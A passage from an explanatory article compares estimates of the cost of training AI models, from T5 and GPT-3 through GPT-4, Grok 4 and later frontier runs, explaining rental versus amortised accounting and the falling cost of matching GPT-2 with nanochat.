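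The final-run costs are estimates for all three companies. Denain and Wu calculated those for the Chinese companies from FLOPs, using a range of utilisation rates and hourly prices. They matched each company's spending to models released about three months later, because companies pay for training before a release. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated final-run cost, and it could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, almost the same as Z.ai's, so the apparent difference between the two companies may not be real.

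Morrison and colleagues present these results as support for their 82.2 percent figure, since the three companies spent 77 to 90 percent of their research computing budgets on something other than final runs. Both analyses show that most of the computation goes into work before the final run. But the Olmo 3 figure covers one family of models, while a company's budget also pays for basic research and unreleased models. The company figures also measure spending rather than FLOPs. Chips stand idle more often during experiments, so the gap between experiments and final runs is probably smaller in computation than in spending.

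None of these multiples includes salaries. In business, a "fully loaded" cost normally includes staff and overheads, but in the 2020 paper it includes only rented computers. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* puts research staff at 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. At those shares, staff would add 40 to 95 percent to the cost of hardware and energy.

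### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

Writers who quoted the 2020 paper often took the price of twenty runs for the price of training a model. With DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, some made the opposite mistake. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company multiplied the length of its final training by an assumed rental price:

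2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

Pre-training accounts for $5.328 million of this. According to the report, the total excludes earlier research and experiments on "architectures, algorithms, or data". It also excludes the training of a separate reasoning model from DeepSeek's R1 series, which helped teach V3 in the last stage. The listed cost of that stage is only $10,000.

Two months later, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeated the figure of about $5.6 million and described it as one fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. The comparison is fair only if the other models' costs also leave out experiments, and the passage does not mention that the $5.6 million excludes them. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, includes a table that lists costs of $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3 and about $2.75 million for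 Olmo 3.1.

The Olmo figure of $2.75 million has the same limitation. It covers 56 days on 1,024 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour, and the developers had already worked out their method on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. At the same price, the 8.34 million GPU-hours used for the whole Olmo 3 family would cost $16.7 million. A government with $2.75 million could repeat the known method but could not pay for the experiments needed to find a new one.

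If DeepSeek's multiple were the same as Olmo 3's, V3 would have cost about $31 million in computing. This is only an illustration, because the technical report gives no figure for the experiments. Any such total would also depend on how much earlier work is included. Two of V3's main design features, which reduce the cost of training and running the model, came from DeepSeek-V2, where the company had already tested them. An accountant could charge that work to V2, V3 or both.

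## The 2020 figures beside later training costs

The largest model in the 2020 table had 1.5 billion parameters, while Google's T5, published in October 2019, had 11 billion. Comparing the smaller model's $80,000 cost with that of a recent frontier model would therefore exaggerate how much costs have grown, so T5 is a fairer starting point. Based on its hardware record, one T5 run would have cost $491,520 at list price, while Sharir and colleagues guessed "well above $1.3 million".

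Sharir and colleagues assumed that computers were rented at list price, whereas later estimates may give the amortised cost of hardware, its full purchase price or a company's total spending. For a single model, the highest of these figures can be 20 or more times the lowest.

### Renting, owning and buying

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) calculated rental and amortised costs for models among the ten largest by training computation when released. They calculated rental cost by multiplying chip-hours by a past cloud price for the same chip, from the provider the developer most likely used. Some of these estimates first appeared in the 2024 report of the AI Index, the project that had received the question that prompted the 2020 paper.

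The amortised cost takes more steps. Cottier and colleagues start with the price of a chip and add the rest of the server and the network. They then reduce this value for the chip's age, because newer chips offer more speed for the same money. At the rate they assume, hardware loses about 28 percent of its value in a year. The run is charged for the value lost while it lasts:

amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

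A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss at the start of the run. Electricity is an additional cost, averaging 9 percent of the total.

By Cottier and colleagues' method, a new fourth-generation TPU costs as little as 38 cents an hour before electricity. They value the chip at $5,176, or about $10,400 with its share of the server and network. Google does not sell TPUs, so the $5,176 is a midpoint between an estimated manufacturing cost of $2,203 and the $12,119 that a comparable GPU would cost. The chip's true value could be more than double or less than half of $5,176.

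Rental costs are on average about twice as high as amortised costs. Epoch AI, where Cottier works, explains that they overstate what many developers pay, since developers often train on their own hardware. For OpenAI's GPT-4, the amortised cost is $40 million and the AI Index's rental estimate is $78 million. For Google's Gemini Ultra, the figures are $30 million and $191 million. Gemini Ultra therefore cost less than GPT-4 when hardware is amortised, but more than twice as much at rental prices.

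Buying the hardware costs far more than using it for one run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the machines used for GPT-4 cost $800 million. That figure is better for judging who can enter the field, but the machines kept most of their value for later work. The rental estimates are the closest match to the 2020 paper's figures.

### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

OpenAI published GPT-3 a few weeks after the 2020 paper. The cloud company Lambda estimated that training it cost $4.6 million, a figure that Fortune (2024) repeated. That is 57 times the paper's estimate for training a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

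Fortune also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put the cost of GPT-4 at "more than" $100 million. This may be consistent with the lower estimates. Cottier and colleagues calculate that GPT-4's hardware cost $90 million over its whole development, and staff costs would take the total above $100 million.

The AI Index estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost $170 million to train. Українська правда's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* cites Epoch AI for the claim that Grok 4 cost nine times as much as Llama 3, which would put Llama 3 at about $54 million. The article does not specify the version of Llama 3, but if it means the 405-billion-parameter model, the two estimates probably differ because they use different hourly prices for computing.

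OpenAI has not disclosed the cost of GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated the size of the cluster partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and gave a low and a high value for each part of the calculation:

40,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours × $1.50 = $130 million

100,000 chips × 165 days × 24 hours × $3.00 = $1.19 billion

Both results are extreme, because they require all three values to be low or all three to be high. Using the geometric midpoint of each range gives a cost of about $390 million. If the three values vary independently, and each is equally likely to be above or below its midpoint by a given factor, there is an 80 percent chance that the cost was between about $205 million and $750 million.

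Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, has a higher central estimate. Epoch AI calculated that training took 246 million hours on H100 chips, which comes to $490 million at roughly $2 an hour. Adding up hardware depreciation and electricity gave the same total, although Cottier and colleagues had found a twofold gap between the two methods. One likely reason for the match is that $2 was a competitive market rate, well below the big cloud providers' list prices.

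The chip-hours are based on vague public statements by xAI and could be too low. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts the run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, which would require 57 percent utilisation to complete in that many chip-hours. Nvidia's own engineers had reached 44 to 52 percent on the earlier A100. At 40 percent, Grok 4 would have cost about $700 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts its carbon emissions at 72,816 tonnes, about half of Epoch AI's figure.

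No higher estimate for a named model had appeared by late 2026. In September, Epoch AI's summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. One reason for the lack of higher estimates is secrecy. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their largest models.

*My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, informally estimates that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model known as "Spud" each took about 10²⁷ FLOPs to train. Its example of 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40 percent utilisation gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs. The post includes no price, but at $2 per chip-hour these amounts of computation would cost $690 million to $860 million, which suggests that training costs kept rising.

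| Model | Date | At rental prices | Amortised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (11 billion) | October 2019 | $0.49 million | – | Calculated from Google's hardware record |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | $4.6 million | – | Lambda, in Fortune |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $78 million | $40 million | AI Index; Cottier and colleagues |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | $191 million | $30 million | AI Index; Cottier and colleagues |
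| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | $170 million | – | AI Index |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $390 million | – | Calculated from Epoch AI's ranges |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $490 million | $490 million | Epoch AI |
| Mythos | 2026 | $690–860 million | – | Calculated from *My picture of the present in AI* |

A leading model does not have to be among the most expensive to train. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same month as GPT-4.5. It told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that training the model had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". In a note quoted by Willison (2025), Mollick added that future models would be much bigger. If "a few tens" means $30 million to $40 million, GPT-4.5 cost about ten times as much.

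### The billion-dollar forecast

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of training frontier models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At rental prices, the factor was 2.5. Individual models are widely scattered around the trend. Excluding Google's TPUs, whose cost is uncertain, growth was nearly threefold a year.

Applied to T5, the 2.4 rate gives the following projections:

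| Model | From the paper's $1.3 million | From the calculated $491,520 | Estimate at rental prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $2.2 million | $0.8 million | $4.6 million |
| GPT-4 | $25 million | $10 million | $78 million |
| Gemini Ultra | $48 million | $18 million | $191 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $83 million | $31 million | $170 million |
| GPT-4.5 | $140 million | $53 million | $390 million |
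| Grok 4 | $190 million | $73 million | $490 million |

Every later estimate is two to four times the projection from the paper's figure. The projection from the calculated price is lower still, so Sharir and colleagues' overestimate happens to bring the forecast closer to the later estimates.

Most of the gap opened in the seven months between T5 and GPT-3, which cost nine times as much. After that, costs followed the trend, growing about 2.5 times a year. Starting from GPT-3's $4.6 million, that rate gives $497 million for Grok 4, almost exactly its estimated cost. The close match is partly luck, given the uncertainty about both models, but it shows how much a projection depends on the model it starts from.

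Cottier and colleagues started from GPT-4's $40 million training cost and predicted that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They also cite an April 2024 interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year.

By December 2026 no published estimate for a particular run had a central value of $1 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the highest inflation-adjusted amortised cost in Epoch AI's database. In July 2026 that cost was roughly ten times GPT-4's, whereas growth of 2.4 times a year would have made it about 18 times. Grok 4 had been above that trend in 2025, so the shortfall arose because no costlier model had been added since. Growth may have slowed, or costlier models may be missing because the database can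 include only those about which enough is known.

The forecast may well have come true without any public record of it. At the October 2026 H100 rental price of $2.74, the forum estimate for Mythos comes to between $950 million and $1.18 billion. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives a faster current growth rate for training costs, 3.5 times a year.

Jeetu Patel, president of the network equipment company Cisco, puts the cost of training a frontier model much higher, at $3 billion to $5 billion, in 华尔街见闻's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, a Chinese financial news item. The item doesn't specify a model or what the figure covers. If it includes all research computing, OpenAI's 2024 ratio of ten to one would put final runs at $300 million to $500 million, in line with the estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 4.

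### What company totals include

The figures in company accounts are larger still. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That was more than the $8.945 billion it spent in the first half of 2026, a total reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

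These totals include the cost of answering users' requests as well as the cost of training. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the same quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and serving its customers takes a great deal of computing. About $5 billion of the quarter's spending went on short-term capacity, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links to the company's return to a loss. A training run as expensive as Grok 4's would have been only 5 percent of the quarter's computing bill.

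### The price of matching GPT-2

The most expensive runs came to cost about a thousand times as much as T5's, but the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell almost as steeply. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy reported matching its performance for about $73 with nanochat, his open-source program for training small language models. He used eight H100s for just over three hours, at $3 per chip-hour.

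Karpathy used CORE, which combines the results of 22 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language understanding, and timed how long nanochat took to pass GPT-2's score of 0.2565. By March he had cut the time to 1.8 hours, or about $43 at the same hourly price. Much of the gain came from switching to a different training dataset. An AI agent that ran experiments on smaller models for about two days found further improvements.

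The cost fell from $43,000 to $73 in seven years, a factor of almost 600, or a factor of 2.5 each year. Cheaper hardware explains the smaller part of the fall. By Cottier and colleagues' figures, a third-generation TPU chip has 12 percent of an H100's speed, so GPT-2's week of training on 128 of them was equivalent to about 2,600 H100-hours. Nanochat needed only 24 H100-hours, so chip time fell by a factor of about 106, while the price of equivalent chip time fell by a factor of between five and six.

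Nanochat differs from GPT-2 in design, however, and was trained on web text that developers had filtered for quality with methods unavailable in 2019. Two models with the same CORE score can also differ on individual tests. Karpathy could check every change to nanochat against CORE, while OpenAI could not have tuned GPT-2 for a benchmark that did not yet exist.

The $73 also excludes the cost of developing the training recipe, including Karpathy's experiments and the years of published research behind them. The later record likewise excludes the agent's two days of trials. GPT-2's $43,000 excludes development too, so the comparison is between two final training runs.

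The paper's models have also become cheaper to train, even without better methods. With the same number of FLOPs and 30 percent utilisation, an H100 at October 2026 prices could train the three BERT models for about $220, $690 and $3,000, each about a ninth of what the same formula gave for the V100.

### Why costs rise and fall together

Frontier training costs rise because developers increase computation faster than chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 suggests that costs grow about 3.4 times a year, close to the 3.5 that Epoch AI reports. The computation needed to reach a fixed score, however, falls over time, and the falling price of each FLOP reduces the cost further.

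Better methods help in both cases, but developers use the savings differently. Karpathy wanted to match a 2019 score and could stop once he did. A company selling access to its best model has to beat its competitors' current models, so it has reason to put the savings into a larger run. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, even a small improvement takes far more computation.

The cost of running a trained model has fallen even faster. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. This decline helps explain the growth in use, but it cannot be compared with the 2020 figures, which are for training.

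Smaller developers can benefit from the falling costs while frontier spending keeps rising. Stanford HAI reports that a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3.1 performed comparably to Grok 4 on several benchmarks, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The $2.75 million quoted for Olmo 3.1's final run is less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4.
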